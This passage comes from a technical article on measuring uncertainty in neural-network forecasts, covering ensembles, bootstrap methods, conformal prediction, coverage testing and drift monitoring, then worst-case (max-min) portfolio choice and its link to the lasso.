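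Networks in ordinary use also change their kernel as they learn. *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) reconstructs a function that describes how a proton's constituents share its momentum. With the kernel fixed at its random start, the ratio of actual error to stated uncertainty was about 9.5 instead of close to 1. The trained network's kernel gave uncertainties that were slightly too large. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) extends the theory of random starts from squared error to classification, but it too describes networks that stay near their starting weights.

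### What an ensemble's spread measures

Most practitioners use a simpler method, the deep ensemble, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017. Practitioners train several networks, often five, on the same data from different random starts. They average the networks' predictions and use the spread between them to measure estimation uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard because they have beaten approximate Bayesian methods in several benchmarks, although the advantage narrows once the individual networks are calibrated.

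Since every network trains on the same data, the spread between their predictions reflects only training randomness. In the earlier stock example, estimation uncertainty had a standard deviation of 0.4% and training randomness had a standard deviation of 0.3%, so the correct standard error for an average of nine networks was 0.41%. The spread between the nine would be about 0.3%. An investor who used it as the standard error would get about 85% coverage from a nominal 95% interval. If she divided it by √9, as is normal for an average, she would get about 37%. The undivided spread does better only because training randomness, which averaging has mostly removed, happens to be about as large as the estimation uncertainty that the spread omits.

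The size of each part depends on the problem. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) trained an ensemble of classifiers on each of many reweighted versions of the data to separate the effect of the data from that of the random seed. The seed accounted for most of the uncertainty, and they argue that this explains why deep ensembles work well.

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, trained 50 networks on the same outcomes and 50 on separately simulated outcomes. In a regression with fewer than 5,000 cases, randomness in the data contributed more variance than randomness in training did. The data's share was still substantial in larger samples.

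Noise may explain part of the difference, since only the data term in the kernel formula grows with noise. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies also used different tasks, networks and measures of uncertainty. If it is right, an ensemble's spread would miss most of the estimation uncertainty in a forecast of noisy data such as stock returns.

### Adding the data term

Sluijterman and colleagues write the variance of an average of M networks as

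variance = data variance + training variance / M

and estimate the two terms separately.

1. Train M networks from different random starts. Each predicts both the average outcome and the noise variance at x. Save a copy of each network when 70% of its training is complete.
2. For each network, simulate new outcomes from its own predicted averages and variances.
3. Return to the saved copy and repeat the last 30% of training on the simulated outcomes.
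4. Estimate the training variance from the spread of the original M networks, and the data variance from the mean squared change between each network and its retrained version.

Starting from a copy saved late in training makes the retrained network likely to end up close to the original, so the difference between them reflects the new outcomes rather than a new random start. The method needs only 30% more training than an ordinary ensemble and gives the same prediction.

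In a simulation based on data about the strength of concrete, the estimated data variance was 6.02 and the training variance was 6.45. For five networks,

standard error = √(6.02 + 6.45/5) = √7.31 = 2.70

With four degrees of freedom and a standard error of 2.70, the half-width of a 95% interval is 2.78 × 2.70, or 7.5. Adding networks can reduce the standard error to 2.45 at best. The undivided spread would be √6.45, or 2.54, which is slightly smaller than the correct standard error of 2.70. In the simulation based on Boston house prices, where the variances were 0.91 and 1.52, the undivided spread would be 1.23, which is larger than the correct standard error of 1.10.

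Sluijterman and colleagues compared 80% intervals on eight such simulations, each with 100 artificial datasets, and measured how far coverage at each test point was from 80%. In the concrete simulation, the root-mean-square gap was 16 percentage points for their method and 29 for an ordinary ensemble. Their method was better on seven of the eight simulations. Part of the improvement arises because the ordinary interval divides the sum of squared deviations by M, the number of networks, instead of M − 1. With five networks, this makes the interval about 11% narrower.

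A typical gap of 16 points is still large, and for one dataset it was 33. Sluijterman and colleagues attribute the worst failures to bias. Their proof of coverage assumes that errors are normally distributed and unbiased, and that the data and training errors are independent. Huang and colleagues made a similar assumption in their 2021 draft, that the data and training errors are uncorrelated, but later called it too restrictive. The simulated outcomes are also independent across cases, so for stock returns the second step would have to include a shock shared by all companies in the same month.

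### Why plain bootstrapping disappointed

The obvious way to include data uncertainty is to train each ensemble member on its own resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues considered this but trained every member on the full data because resampling made predictions worse. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that each member is trained without the cases its resample leaves out. In Sluijterman and colleagues' simulations, resampling often increased the prediction error by about 20%.

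Their intervals from the plain bootstrap were also poor, with a typical coverage gap of 57 points on the concrete dataset. On another dataset, coverage was close to zero at almost every test point, even though the intervals were only about 14% narrower than those of an ordinary ensemble, which did well there. A moderate loss of accuracy probably doesn't explain this, so something else may have gone wrong. Meng and Li's simulations, in which the naive bootstrap covered 95–97%, suggest that the method is less accurate than its rivals but not useless.

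*Twin-Boot* (2025) identifies another obstacle, which is that two networks trained on different resamples can settle in unrelated minima. Little of the difference between them then comes from the data. The method starts two networks from the same weights, trains each on its own resample, and periodically resets both to their mean. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training. The method improved the calibration of image classifiers, but that is not evidence of coverage for a regression average.

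Resampling and new random starts cannot reveal an error that all the networks share. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to imitate a physics simulation of a car's bumper beam. Their average was accurate to within about 3%, but bands meant to cover 95% covered only 42% on average and 5% in the worst test. In two of the five tests, nine of the networks agreed almost perfectly and were wrong in the same direction. The tenth, which had trained badly, improved coverage in the other three tests by widening the band.

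*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found a similar shortfall in networks that predict a robot's motion. For ensembles whose five members share most of their layers, the squared error one step ahead was 7.6 times what the spread implied. Ensembles of independently trained members came closest to the right scale, but their spread was also too small. Such a spread may still help rank predictions from most to least certain, but a user who needs a half-width would have to rescale it against known errors.

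### A bound without retraining

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear ℓ²-regularized least squares*, use only one trained network. They ask how much the prediction at x would change if each training outcome changed slightly, and calculate this from the slopes and curvature at the trained weights. For normal noise with variance σ², define

SE² = σ² × expected value of Σ (∂ĝ(x)/∂yᵢ)²

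This is essentially the delta method's standard error with a penalty on large weights, which makes the curvature matrix invertible. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori prove that, with 95% probability, the prediction differs from its average over repeated samples of outcomes by at most 4.27 SE plus a term of order 1/n. The multiplier is 4.27 rather than the usual 1.96 because the result holds for any sample size and does not require the predictions to be normal.

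The bound applies to any local minimum of the penalised error, so the network need not stay near its starting weights. An algorithm that never forms the full curvature matrix makes the calculation feasible for large networks. But the bound does not account for bias, and it requires the trained weights to change smoothly as the outcomes change. It therefore does not cover the possibility that another random start would have led to a different minimum.

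In simulations with 10 or 100 inputs and a 99% target, the bound covered the true average at 80–100% of test points, while a bootstrap of ten networks covered it at 31–83%. The comparison is unfair to the bootstrap because, even under ideal conditions, the range of ten resampled predictions contains the true average only about 82% of the time. The results for the bound are also not a strict test of the theorem, because Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori set two unknown constants in it to 1.

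They also meant to test predictions in a region without training data, by removing cases whose inputs all lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With ten inputs, fewer than one case in 10,000 falls in that region, so they removed almost nothing. Only the experiment with one input tests this properly. In that experiment, the intervals widened in the gap, but the bootstrap's did not widen enough.

### Posterior draws

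Bayesian methods can be used even when many sets of weights fit the data equally well, because each set keeps some probability. The analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights, and updates it with the data to obtain a posterior. She then draws many sets of weights from the posterior, computes the forecast at x from each, and takes the middle 95% of the forecasts as her interval.

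This interval contains the true average with 95% probability if the prior and the noise model are right, but it is not guaranteed to contain the true average in 95% of repeated samples. This probability and the coverage in repeated samples agree in large samples for models with a fixed number of identifiable parameters. Jain and Bates use that result to connect the bootstrap with Bayesian uncertainty, but the result's conditions exclude networks in which many settings of the weights compute the same function.

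Allena (2021), in *Three essays on estimation uncertainty*, used a Bayesian method to estimate standard errors for neural-network forecasts of stock returns. Exact posteriors for networks are impractical to compute, so he used networks with dropout, which have an approximate Bayesian interpretation. Each forecast made with a different random set of neurons switched off counts as a draw from the posterior. Allena also gave a frequentist justification and checked the calibration of the intervals in simulations, then used the standard errors to choose stocks.

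The width of dropout intervals is highly sensitive to the dropout rate, the share of neurons switched off. Huang and colleagues had to tune this rate, and coverage was still often too low. Sluijterman and colleagues add that a single rate controls the uncertainty for all inputs, so the analyst cannot correct the uncertainty for one kind of input without changing it for the rest.

Common shocks require more than a prior on the weights. In the earlier constant-only forecast for 500 stocks over 240 months, treating all 120,000 returns as independent gives the constant a posterior standard deviation of 0.029% under a flat prior, a tenth of the correct 0.29%. A normal prior on the constant can only make it smaller. The analyst must add an unknown shock for each month, shared by all stocks, and a prior on the standard deviation of these shocks. If that prior allows the shocks' standard deviation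 to be estimated from the data, at about 4.5%, the constant's posterior standard deviation rises to 0.29%. If the prior fixes the shocks' standard deviation at 1%, the constant's is only 0.07%. For individual stocks, the analyst must also model how exposure to the shocks varies with a company's characteristics, or the intervals will be too narrow for the most exposed companies.

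## Testing whether an interval covers the truth

An investor cannot tell from an interval alone whether it is too narrow. She can check 95% prediction intervals by waiting to see whether about 95% of later returns fall inside them, as they should if the intervals are sound. This check doesn't work for confidence intervals, because their target is the true average g(x), which nobody observes. Researchers can count how often confidence intervals contain g(x) only by choosing a g and simulating data from it.

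### Why held-out outcomes are not enough

A prediction interval can appear sound in a coverage test even when the confidence interval inside it is wrong. In the running example, a 95% prediction interval that allowed for the 5% noise but ignored the 0.4% standard error would still contain 94.93% of outcomes. Detecting that shortfall from 95% at two standard errors would take about 350,000 independent outcomes.

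Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, object to the usual practice of ranking methods by their performance on held-out outcomes from ten public datasets. An overestimate of the noise can hide an underestimate of estimation uncertainty. An interval can also have the right coverage only on average. In one of their examples, a 68% interval of constant width contained 65% of outcomes, although it was too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others. An analyst can often reach the intended coverage by adjusting one setting, such as the noise variance in a network with dropout.

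Sluijterman and colleagues later compared four methods on simulated data about a ship's propulsion system, as part of their work on bootstrapped deep ensembles. A form of dropout had the best 80% prediction intervals, with a typical coverage gap of 3 percentage points, but the typical gap for its 80% confidence intervals was 55 points.

Even if we knew g, one training set would not be enough to test coverage. Suppose the truth is a straight line through the origin, g(x) = ax, and the analyst has an exact 95% interval for the slope a. The resulting interval for g(x) contains the truth at every x if the slope interval contains a, and otherwise misses it at every x except zero. Coverage across test cases with nonzero x is therefore either 100% or 0%, even though the method is sound. A network's errors are less closely linked, but common shocks have a similar effect on stock forecasts, because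 a lucky decade for the market raises nearly all the forecasts together.

### Building the test

A proper test repeats the whole analysis on many artificial training sets.

1. Fit a model to the real data and treat its predictions as the true averages g. Fit a second model to the size of the noise. If real cases share shocks, simulate shared shocks too.
2. Choose a set of test inputs and keep them fixed.
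3. Generate a new training set, train the network from scratch, and compute the interval at every test input.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. Coverage at a test input is the share of repetitions in which its interval contained g(x).
5. Report how coverage varies across the test inputs, as well as its average, and report the average width.

Reporting interval width matters because extremely wide intervals always have excellent coverage. Coverage at each input matters too, because intervals that contain the true value for 100% of typical companies and 75% of unusual ones could average 95% coverage, and abstention is supposed to help with the unusual ones. Madrid Padilla and colleagues, for instance, report coverage averaged over new inputs, which cannot reveal this pattern.

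Sluijterman and colleagues built their simulators from random forests. They trained one forest on a real dataset to serve as g and another on its squared residuals as the noise variance, then drew new outcomes from a normal distribution. They kept the inputs fixed, so their test leaves out the uncertainty from sampling these cases rather than others.

The choice of simulator can favour a method. A forest's predictions change in steps, which a small network may fit poorly, so the test may exaggerate bias. Using a trained network as the truth would hide approximation bias, as the residual and wild bootstraps do. Testing with two quite different simulators is an easy precaution.

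Simulation is also a better test of prediction intervals. *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks* (2025) uses 500 training sets and 2,000 test points, and draws 5,000 outcomes at each point to estimate the chance that the interval contains the next outcome. The coverage of the naive benchmark interval stayed below the nominal level even with large training samples.

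### How many repetitions

Estimated coverage is a proportion, so its standard error is √(c(1 − c)/R), where c is the true coverage and R is the number of repetitions. For a true coverage of 95% at one test input:

| Repetitions | Standard error | Usual range of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 91–99% |
| 300 | 1.3 points | 92.5–97.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 93.6–96.4% |

An estimate of 93% is therefore weak evidence of a problem with 300 repetitions and fairly strong evidence with 1,000. The normal approximation behind these ranges is inaccurate for small R, so Huang and colleagues report exact binomial intervals. They used only 40 repetitions for their real datasets with added noise. If 38 of the 40 intervals contain the truth, the exact 95% interval for coverage runs from 83% to 99%.

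Averaging over test inputs reduces the error, but by less than averaging over as many independent trials would. Meng and Li averaged over 80 points in each of 300 repetitions. All 80 intervals in a repetition come from the same networks, so the 24,000 intervals give much less information than 24,000 independent trials.

Looking for the worst test input creates the opposite problem. Even if coverage were exactly 95% at each of 80 inputs, with independent errors, the lowest of the 80 estimates would be around 92% with 300 repetitions. With the 100 repetitions that Sluijterman and colleagues used, the estimated coverage of a perfect 80% interval would typically be off by 4 points. The 16-point gap they found for concrete strength is far too large to be due to chance.

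### What each failure looks like

Coverage can show that an interval fails, but not why it fails. To look for the cause, the analyst can check whether the t-statistics (each forecast's error divided by its standard error) follow a standard normal curve at each test input.

Bias moves the curve away from zero without widening it. If the bias is one standard error upward, about 17% of the intervals lie entirely above g(x) and 0.15% lie entirely below it. Sluijterman and colleagues found such bias at some points in their simulation of Boston house prices, but at most points the errors were centred near zero. The analyst should look at each input separately, because pooling inputs with opposite biases can produce a curve that is centred on zero but too wide, which looks like a different fault.

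Treating dependent cases as independent makes the curve of t-statistics too wide but leaves it centred. In the earlier forecast from 500 stocks that used only a constant, the naive standard error was a tenth of the correct one, so the t-statistics would have a standard deviation of 10. Liao and colleagues detected the wrong bootstraps this way, but only because their simulator included common shocks. The naive formula will pass a test on data with independent noise.

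Poor training can produce either pattern. Networks whose training stops too early often predict values too close to the overall average, which biases them upward where g is low and downward where g is high. If only a few runs get stuck, most t-statistics look normal and a handful are extreme. The simplest check is to train for longer and see whether coverage changes, as it did in Meng and Li's simulations.

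When an analyst adjusts a method until its t-statistics look right on the test data, the tuning shows up only on a different test. An analyst who chooses the subsample size or dropout rate by its simulated coverage should therefore measure the final coverage on functions that were not used to make that choice.

### Conformal prediction

Prediction intervals can come with a guarantee that needs no simulation. Split conformal prediction works as follows.

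1. Divide the data at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the network on the training set only.
3. Compute the absolute error |y − ĝ(x)| for each of the m calibration cases and sort these errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a 95% interval, let Q be the error in position 0.95 × (m + 1), rounded up.
5. For a new case, the interval is ĝ(x) ± Q.

With 199 calibration cases, Q is the 190th smallest error. The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new case's error is then equally likely to take any of the 200 positions among the calibration errors, so it has a 95% chance of being in the first 190. This argument holds even for a bad network, because its larger errors make Q larger.

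The guarantee concerns outcomes because the method compares the error of one outcome with the errors of others, without using g(x). If the noise is symmetric, an interval that excludes g(x) misses the outcome at least half the time, so a method that misses 5% of outcomes can miss g(x) at most 10% of the time. But the interval is far wider than needed to cover g(x). In the running example, Q would be about 9.8%, while the confidence interval has a half-width of 0.78%. Meng and Li reject conformal intervals for inference on averages for this reason.

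The basic method gives every case the same half-width, so an abstention rule cannot use the width to identify the least certain cases. The 95% coverage is also an average over all cases. When stocks share monthly shocks, nearly all the intervals may contain the true value in a calm month, while many may miss it at the same time in a crash.

### Bootstrap and conformal intervals compared

In *Constructing Prediction Intervals with Neural Networks* (2022), Contarino, Schubert Kabban and colleagues compared the two approaches on eleven datasets. For each dataset, they set aside 100 test cases, built 95% prediction intervals from the rest, and repeated this ten times.

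Their main bootstrap method averages the networks' predictions and adds the variance between networks to an estimate of the noise. In full conformal prediction, the analyst retrains the network for every candidate outcome of every test case and keeps the candidates that fit the data. Cross-conformal prediction divides the data into parts, uses each part in turn for calibration, and averages the results. The last column below shows each method's interval width relative to the narrowest intervals any method produced on the same dataset, averaged over the eleven datasets.

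| Method | Networks trained | Coverage across datasets | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 1,000 | 95–100% | 1.33 |
| Full conformal | 10,001 | 94–96% | 1.16 |
| Cross-conformal, 20 parts | 20 | 94–100% | 1.13 |
| Split conformal | 1 | 92–96% | 1.39 |

Contarino and colleagues recommend cross-conformal prediction, which gave narrower intervals than the bootstrap and needed a fiftieth as much training. Split conformal intervals were wide on some of the smaller datasets, probably because the network trained on only half the cases.

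The bootstrap's excess coverage probably arises because its formula counts estimation uncertainty twice. The formula estimates the noise from each network's errors on cases outside its resample, which already include estimation uncertainty, and then adds the variance between networks. This double counting should matter least when noise dominates, and coverage was 95.0% for predicting the release year of songs, where the intervals were generally wider than half the range of outcomes. The result is therefore evidence against this formula more than against bootstrapping, and is weak evidence about bootstrap confidence intervals.

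The extra width of the bootstrap intervals helped in subgroups. For Boston neighbourhoods beside the Charles River, where homes cost more, the bootstrap intervals had 95% coverage. The two conformal methods had 79% and 86%, although the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which method had which figure. In data on the heating needs of buildings, split conformal coverage was 81% for predictions between 20 and 30 units, compared with 99% for the bootstrap. Contarino and colleagues suggest calibrating separately for each group or scaling the interval width to local uncertainty.

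Scaling intervals by predicted error size can make coverage much more even across cases. In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) applied conformal prediction to a model that ranks stocks. With unscaled intervals, coverage differed by 22 percentage points between the most and least uncertain thirds of the cases. Dividing each error by a predicted error size, using only information available at the time, reduced the difference to 4.4 points.

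### When the relation changes after training

All these tests assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data. But the relation between inputs and outcomes can change while the inputs look the same. For example, investors might stop rewarding companies with strong momentum, even though just as many companies have it. Sanderink's single-author preprint is mainly about whether a model's uncertainty scores can reveal such a change.

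An alarm based on a model's uncertainty scores cannot detect a change that leaves the distribution of the inputs the same. Once training ends, the interval's half-width at x depends only on x, and so does any other uncertainty score that the model computes from the inputs. The scores therefore have the same distribution before and after the change, so the alarm must go off equally often in both periods.

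To allow for some movement in the inputs, let δ be the total variation distance between their distributions before and after the change. This is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. Suppose an alarm goes off with probability a after the change and b before it. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates in the two periods, is

½(a + 1 − b) = ½(1 + (a − b)) ≤ ½(1 + δ)

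The inequality holds because the alarm going off is an event that depends only on the inputs. If δ is 0.2, no alarm of this kind can have a balanced accuracy above 60%, and if δ is zero, none can do better than chance. The same limit applies to alarms that use the mean, the spread or the highest score across all stocks, and to alarms that follow the scores over time, provided δ describes the whole sequence of inputs.

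Sanderink acknowledges that research on data streams had already established the basic point. The paper adds an analysis of why pooling scores across stocks helps so little even when the inputs do move. If N scores have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, their mean has variance

σ²(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ)

With 100 stocks and a correlation of 0.2, the mean is about as noisy as the mean of five independent scores. Adding more stocks would hardly reduce the noise.

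### Three tests of the bound

Sanderink measured detection by AUROC, which is the same as the AUC used earlier for hospital readmissions. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detection score was the average error that a second model predicted from the inputs.

In the first test, an image classifier received 95 batches of 10,000 images, each batch blurred or otherwise corrupted in a different way. The average score identified the batches on which the classifier's loss had more than doubled, with an AUROC of 0.955. Corruption changes the images, so in this test the problem is visible in the inputs.

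The second test kept the original images and shuffled their labels in 95 ways. The classifier's loss ranged from 0.46 to 16.3, but the AUROC was exactly 0.500. Seven other measures, including the disagreement between two classifiers, also fell to 0.500. The test illustrates the argument but adds no evidence for it, because the result is true by construction, as Sanderink says. Every shuffle leaves the images, and therefore the scores, unchanged.

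The third test used a model based on decision trees to rank up to 100 American stocks with links to AI. Over 1,865 trading days, the average score detected days when the ranking failed with an AUROC of about 0.55. The scores did carry some information about individual stocks, where their correlation with the size of the error was 0.19.

The score of 0.55 fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because nobody knows whether the inputs stayed the same on the bad days, and daily ranking success is so noisy that most detectors fail on it. Measures based on past outcomes scored only 0.51 to 0.52 on the same target. In the first five months of 2024, the average score reached 0.75, which Sanderink attributes to a change in the inputs at the same time.

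### Monitoring outcomes

The inputs may not show whether the forecasts are reliable, so the user has to compare the forecasts with outcomes. The hospital that received Meng and Li's readmission networks could easily have done this. Among 60 patients flagged with a readmission risk above 50%, it would have expected at least 30 readmissions but seen about 19, nearly three standard deviations too few.

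Sanderink's model forecast returns over 20 trading days, however, so a monitor that waits for complete results is always at least 20 trading days behind. A faster version compares the ranking with the first five days of returns. It keeps a running total of how far results fall below their normal level, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Its AUROC for detecting breakdowns in the ranking was 0.796, against 0.714 for the slower monitor.

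Of the 21 breakdowns with no earlier warning in the inputs, the faster monitor caught 10 and the slower one caught 5. When both caught the same breakdown, the faster one typically did so 25 trading days earlier. However, Sanderink defined breakdowns by realised ranking success, which gives any monitor of outcomes an advantage.

Missing 11 of 21 is not surprising given how noisy returns are. Sanderink calculates that detecting a fall of 0.028 in the correlation between predicted and actual rankings would take about 722 trading days with this set of stocks, or nearly three years. An investor could lose a lot of money in that time while the confidence intervals stayed just as narrow. Retraining helps only gradually, as outcomes from after the change enter the training data.

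### The methods side by side

None of the methods below protects against a change in the data after training. The compute requirements are for typical published settings, and n is the number of training cases.

| Method | Target | Cost | Main assumption | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form standard error (Liao and colleagues) | True average | One network and one linear regression | Training reaches the minimum, and the Fourier terms capture the network's response to shocks | Can be too narrow for unusual companies; omits training randomness |
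| k-step bootstrap (Liao and colleagues) | True average | One network, plus k epochs per resample | Cases with a common shock share a random draw | Too narrow if k is too small or the draws ignore common shocks |
| Residual bootstrap widened for bias (Madrid Padilla and colleagues) | True average | 2,500 networks | Independent cases, bounded outcomes, exact minimum | Same width for every case |
| Ensemble subsampling (Meng and Li) | True average | About n to 2n networks, each on part of the data | Independent cases, negligible bias | Bias shifts the center |
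| Batching and cheap bootstrap (Huang and colleagues) | True average | 8–10 networks | Very wide networks that stay near their starting weights | Width varies greatly by chance |
| Deep ensemble | True average | About 5 networks | Training randomness accounts for most of the uncertainty | Misses uncertainty from the data |
| Bootstrapped deep ensemble (Sluijterman and colleagues) | True average | 30% more than a deep ensemble | Normal, unbiased errors | Low coverage where all the networks share a bias |
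| Dropout | True average | One network, many forecasts | One dropout rate suits all inputs | Width depends on the rate and is often too small |
| Bound without retraining (Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori) | The network's average prediction | One network and a curvature calculation | Predictions change smoothly with the training outcomes | Ignores bias and other possible minima |
| Split conformal | Next outcome | One network | Exchangeable cases | Far too wide for averages; uneven coverage across groups |
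| Cross-conformal | Next outcome | 5–20 networks | Exchangeable cases | Far too wide for averages; uneven coverage across groups |

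## Deciding by the worst case in the interval

An investor cannot choose a holding from a confidence interval alone, because buying may be better for some of the averages inside it and selling short for others. Under the worst-case rule, the investor judges each possible holding by the average in the interval that is least favourable to it. Economists developed the rule for bets on draws from urns and then for portfolios, long before anyone applied it to a neural network.

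### Max-min utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule its standard foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989). They start from Ellsberg's urns and suggest that a player who knows too little to settle on one probability considers a set of probabilities and values each bet by its lowest expected utility. Suppose she thinks the unknown urn could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 red balls out of 100, with the rest black. The lowest expected value of a bet that pays $100 is then $30, whether she bets on red or black. The known urn holds 50 balls of each colour, so the same bet is worth $50 there, and she prefers the known urn for either colour.

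Under the independence axiom of ordinary expected utility theory, mixing two options with the same third option never changes their ranking. Our player violates this axiom. She is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn. If each bet is mixed half and half with a bet on black, the red bet becomes an even mixture of red and black, which wins half the time whatever the urn contains, while the black bet stays the same. She now prefers the mixture because it hedges against the urn's unknown contents.

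Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the third option is constant, meaning its payoff does not depend on the unknown, so mixing it in cannot hedge anything. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. They prove that a person satisfies these two axioms and three standard ones exactly when she ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set of probabilities.

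The theorem supports deciding by the worst case over a set of probability distributions, but the set comes from the person's own preferences. The axioms don't require it to be a 95% confidence interval or specify how it should change as data arrive. Gilboa and Schmeidler also offer a statistical interpretation, in which the set contains every distribution that could have produced the data. Under that interpretation, their axioms imply the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, but someone must still decide which distributions to include.

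### A range of prices without trade

In *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, Dow and Werlang (1992) applied similar preferences to an investor choosing between a safe asset and an uncertain one. They used non-additive probabilities, which allow the chances of an event and its opposite to add up to less than one. When these probabilities meet a technical condition called convexity, the investor makes the same choices as someone who judges each option by its worst case over a set of ordinary probabilities.

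Dow and Werlang show that there is a range of prices at which the investor neither buys the uncertain asset nor sells it short. Under expected utility there is exactly one such price. For example, an asset might pay either $110 or $90, with a chance of the higher payment somewhere between 40% and 60%. A buyer's worst case is an average payment of $98 and a short seller's is $102, so the investor does nothing at any price in between.

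Someone who puts the chance at exactly 50% will trade at any price other than $100, however much she dislikes risk. At $99.50 her expected profit is 50 cents for each unit she buys. The penalty for risk grows with the square of the number of units, while expected profit grows only in proportion to it, so a small enough purchase is always worthwhile.

### One risky asset

In mean-variance choice, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, an investor values a holding by its expected excess return minus a penalty for its variance. She chooses the share w of her wealth to hold in the asset by maximising wμ − (γ/2)w²σ², where μ is the average excess return, σ² is its variance and γ is her risk aversion, which gives the textbook holding w = μ/(γσ²).

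*Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty* (Garlappi, Uppal and Wang, 2007) replaces the single estimate of μ with a confidence interval around it. For each possible holding, the investor finds the worst average in the interval, then chooses the holding that does best in its worst case. Liao and colleagues use the same framework with a network's forecast, ẑ, and the half-width of its interval, q.

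For a long position, the worst average is the low end of the interval, ẑ − q. For a short position it is the high end, ẑ + q, because a short seller loses when the price rises. Either way, the worst case costs q for every dollar of the position, so the investor maximises

wẑ − q|w| − (γ/2)w²σ²

The solution (Corollary 5) is

w = (ẑ − q)/(γσ²) if ẑ is above q

w = (ẑ + q)/(γσ²) if ẑ is below −q

w = 0 if ẑ is between −q and q

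She therefore moves the plug-in holding towards zero by q/(γσ²), and holds nothing if that would take it past zero.

The no-action range exists because |w| has a kink at zero. The first dollar she buys or sells short costs her q in the worst case, so a forecast smaller than q in absolute value justifies neither. The variance penalty has no kink and is negligible for a small holding.

In the running example, the forecast is 0.6%, its standard error is 0.4%, and returns have a standard deviation of 5%. With a risk aversion γ of 2 instead of the earlier 5, the plug-in holding is 0.006 / (2 × 0.05²), or 120% of wealth, so the investor borrows to buy the stock.

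| Confidence level | Half-width q | Worst average for a buyer | Share of wealth in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in rule | 0 | 0.600% | 120% |
| 25% | 0.127% | 0.473% | 94.5% |
| 50% | 0.270% | 0.330% | 66% |
| 75% | 0.460% | 0.140% | 28% |
| 95% | 0.784% | −0.184% | 0% |

The holding reaches zero at a confidence level of about 87%, where q equals the forecast. An investor with risk aversion γ = 5 would hold less at every lower level but would stop investing at the same level, because γ does not affect the no-action range.

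The simple rule of staying out whenever the interval includes zero has the same no-action range as the worst-case rule, but jumps to the full plug-in holding at the edge of that range. At the 95% level, a forecast of 0.80% would put 160% of her wealth in the stock under the simple rule and about 3% under the worst-case rule. The worst-case rule is therefore much less sensitive to chance errors in q, such as those from using only 100 bootstrap resamples. An error of 0.07 percentage points in q changes the worst-case holding by at most 14% of her wealth, but could switch the simple rule's holding between zero and 160%.

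Liao and colleagues concede that holding nothing may look excessively conservative. They reply that, according to the finance researcher Hendrik Bessembinder (2018), many stocks do not beat Treasury bills by a significant margin. Bessembinder attributes the whole US equity premium to about 5% of stocks. This is weak support for abstaining, because it concerns realized returns, not expected returns. If every stock has the same small chance of an enormous gain, most will do worse than Treasury bills even though all have high expected returns.

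### Many assets and the lasso

With several risky assets, Liao and colleagues give each its own interval and suppose that every average can be at its worst at the same time. The investor can then find the worst average for each asset separately, at a cost of qᵢ|wᵢ|. Writing V for the covariance matrix of returns, they show (Theorem 4) that she should choose the holdings that minimise

(γ/2)w′Vw − Σ wᵢẑᵢ + Σ qᵢ|wᵢ|

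This is a version of the lasso, a regression method that penalises the absolute size of each coefficient and so sets many of them to exactly zero. She solves it with standard software by factoring V into LL′ and running a lasso regression of L⁻¹ẑ/√γ on the columns of √γL′, with penalty qᵢ on coefficient i.

A stock no longer has to beat zero by q to earn a place. It has to beat the return that would compensate for the risk it shares with the rest of the portfolio. Stock i gets a weight of zero when

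|ẑᵢ − γ × (covariance of stock i with the portfolio)| ≤ qᵢ

Suppose stocks A and B have forecasts of 0.8% and 0.5%, interval half-widths of 0.2%, standard deviations of 5%, and returns with a correlation of 0.6. With γ = 2, the investor puts 120% of her wealth in A and nothing in B, even though B's interval, from 0.3% to 0.7%, excludes zero. Her position in A already exposes her to much of B's risk, so B would have to return 0.36% on average just to compensate her for the risk it adds. B's forecast exceeds that by only 0.14 percentage points, less than the half-width q.

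Other researchers had already used shrinkage penalties to build portfolios, because the plug-in rule turns small forecasting errors into extreme holdings when there are many similar assets. Liao and colleagues give an economic reason for such penalties. An uncertainty-averse investor acts as if she paid a fee of qᵢ for every dollar she holds in stock i, long or short. The half-width therefore sets the size of the penalty, and she chooses only the confidence level.

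The equivalence does not show that uncertainty aversion is why lasso portfolios work. Statisticians use the lasso because it predicts well when most true coefficients are near zero, and it may help with portfolios for the same reason. The theorem also assumes that the variances and correlations of returns are known. Liao and colleagues justify this by citing Chopra and Ziemba, who found that uncertainty about average returns affects portfolios much more than uncertainty about variances.

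### Forecast errors that move together

The separate intervals form a box, and the worst case is always at one of its corners. For an investor with only long positions, it is the corner where every forecast is too high, which is realistic because common shocks can push all the stocks down together. For an investor who buys one stock and shorts another, it is the corner where the forecast is too high for the first stock and too low for the second, which common shocks make unlikely.

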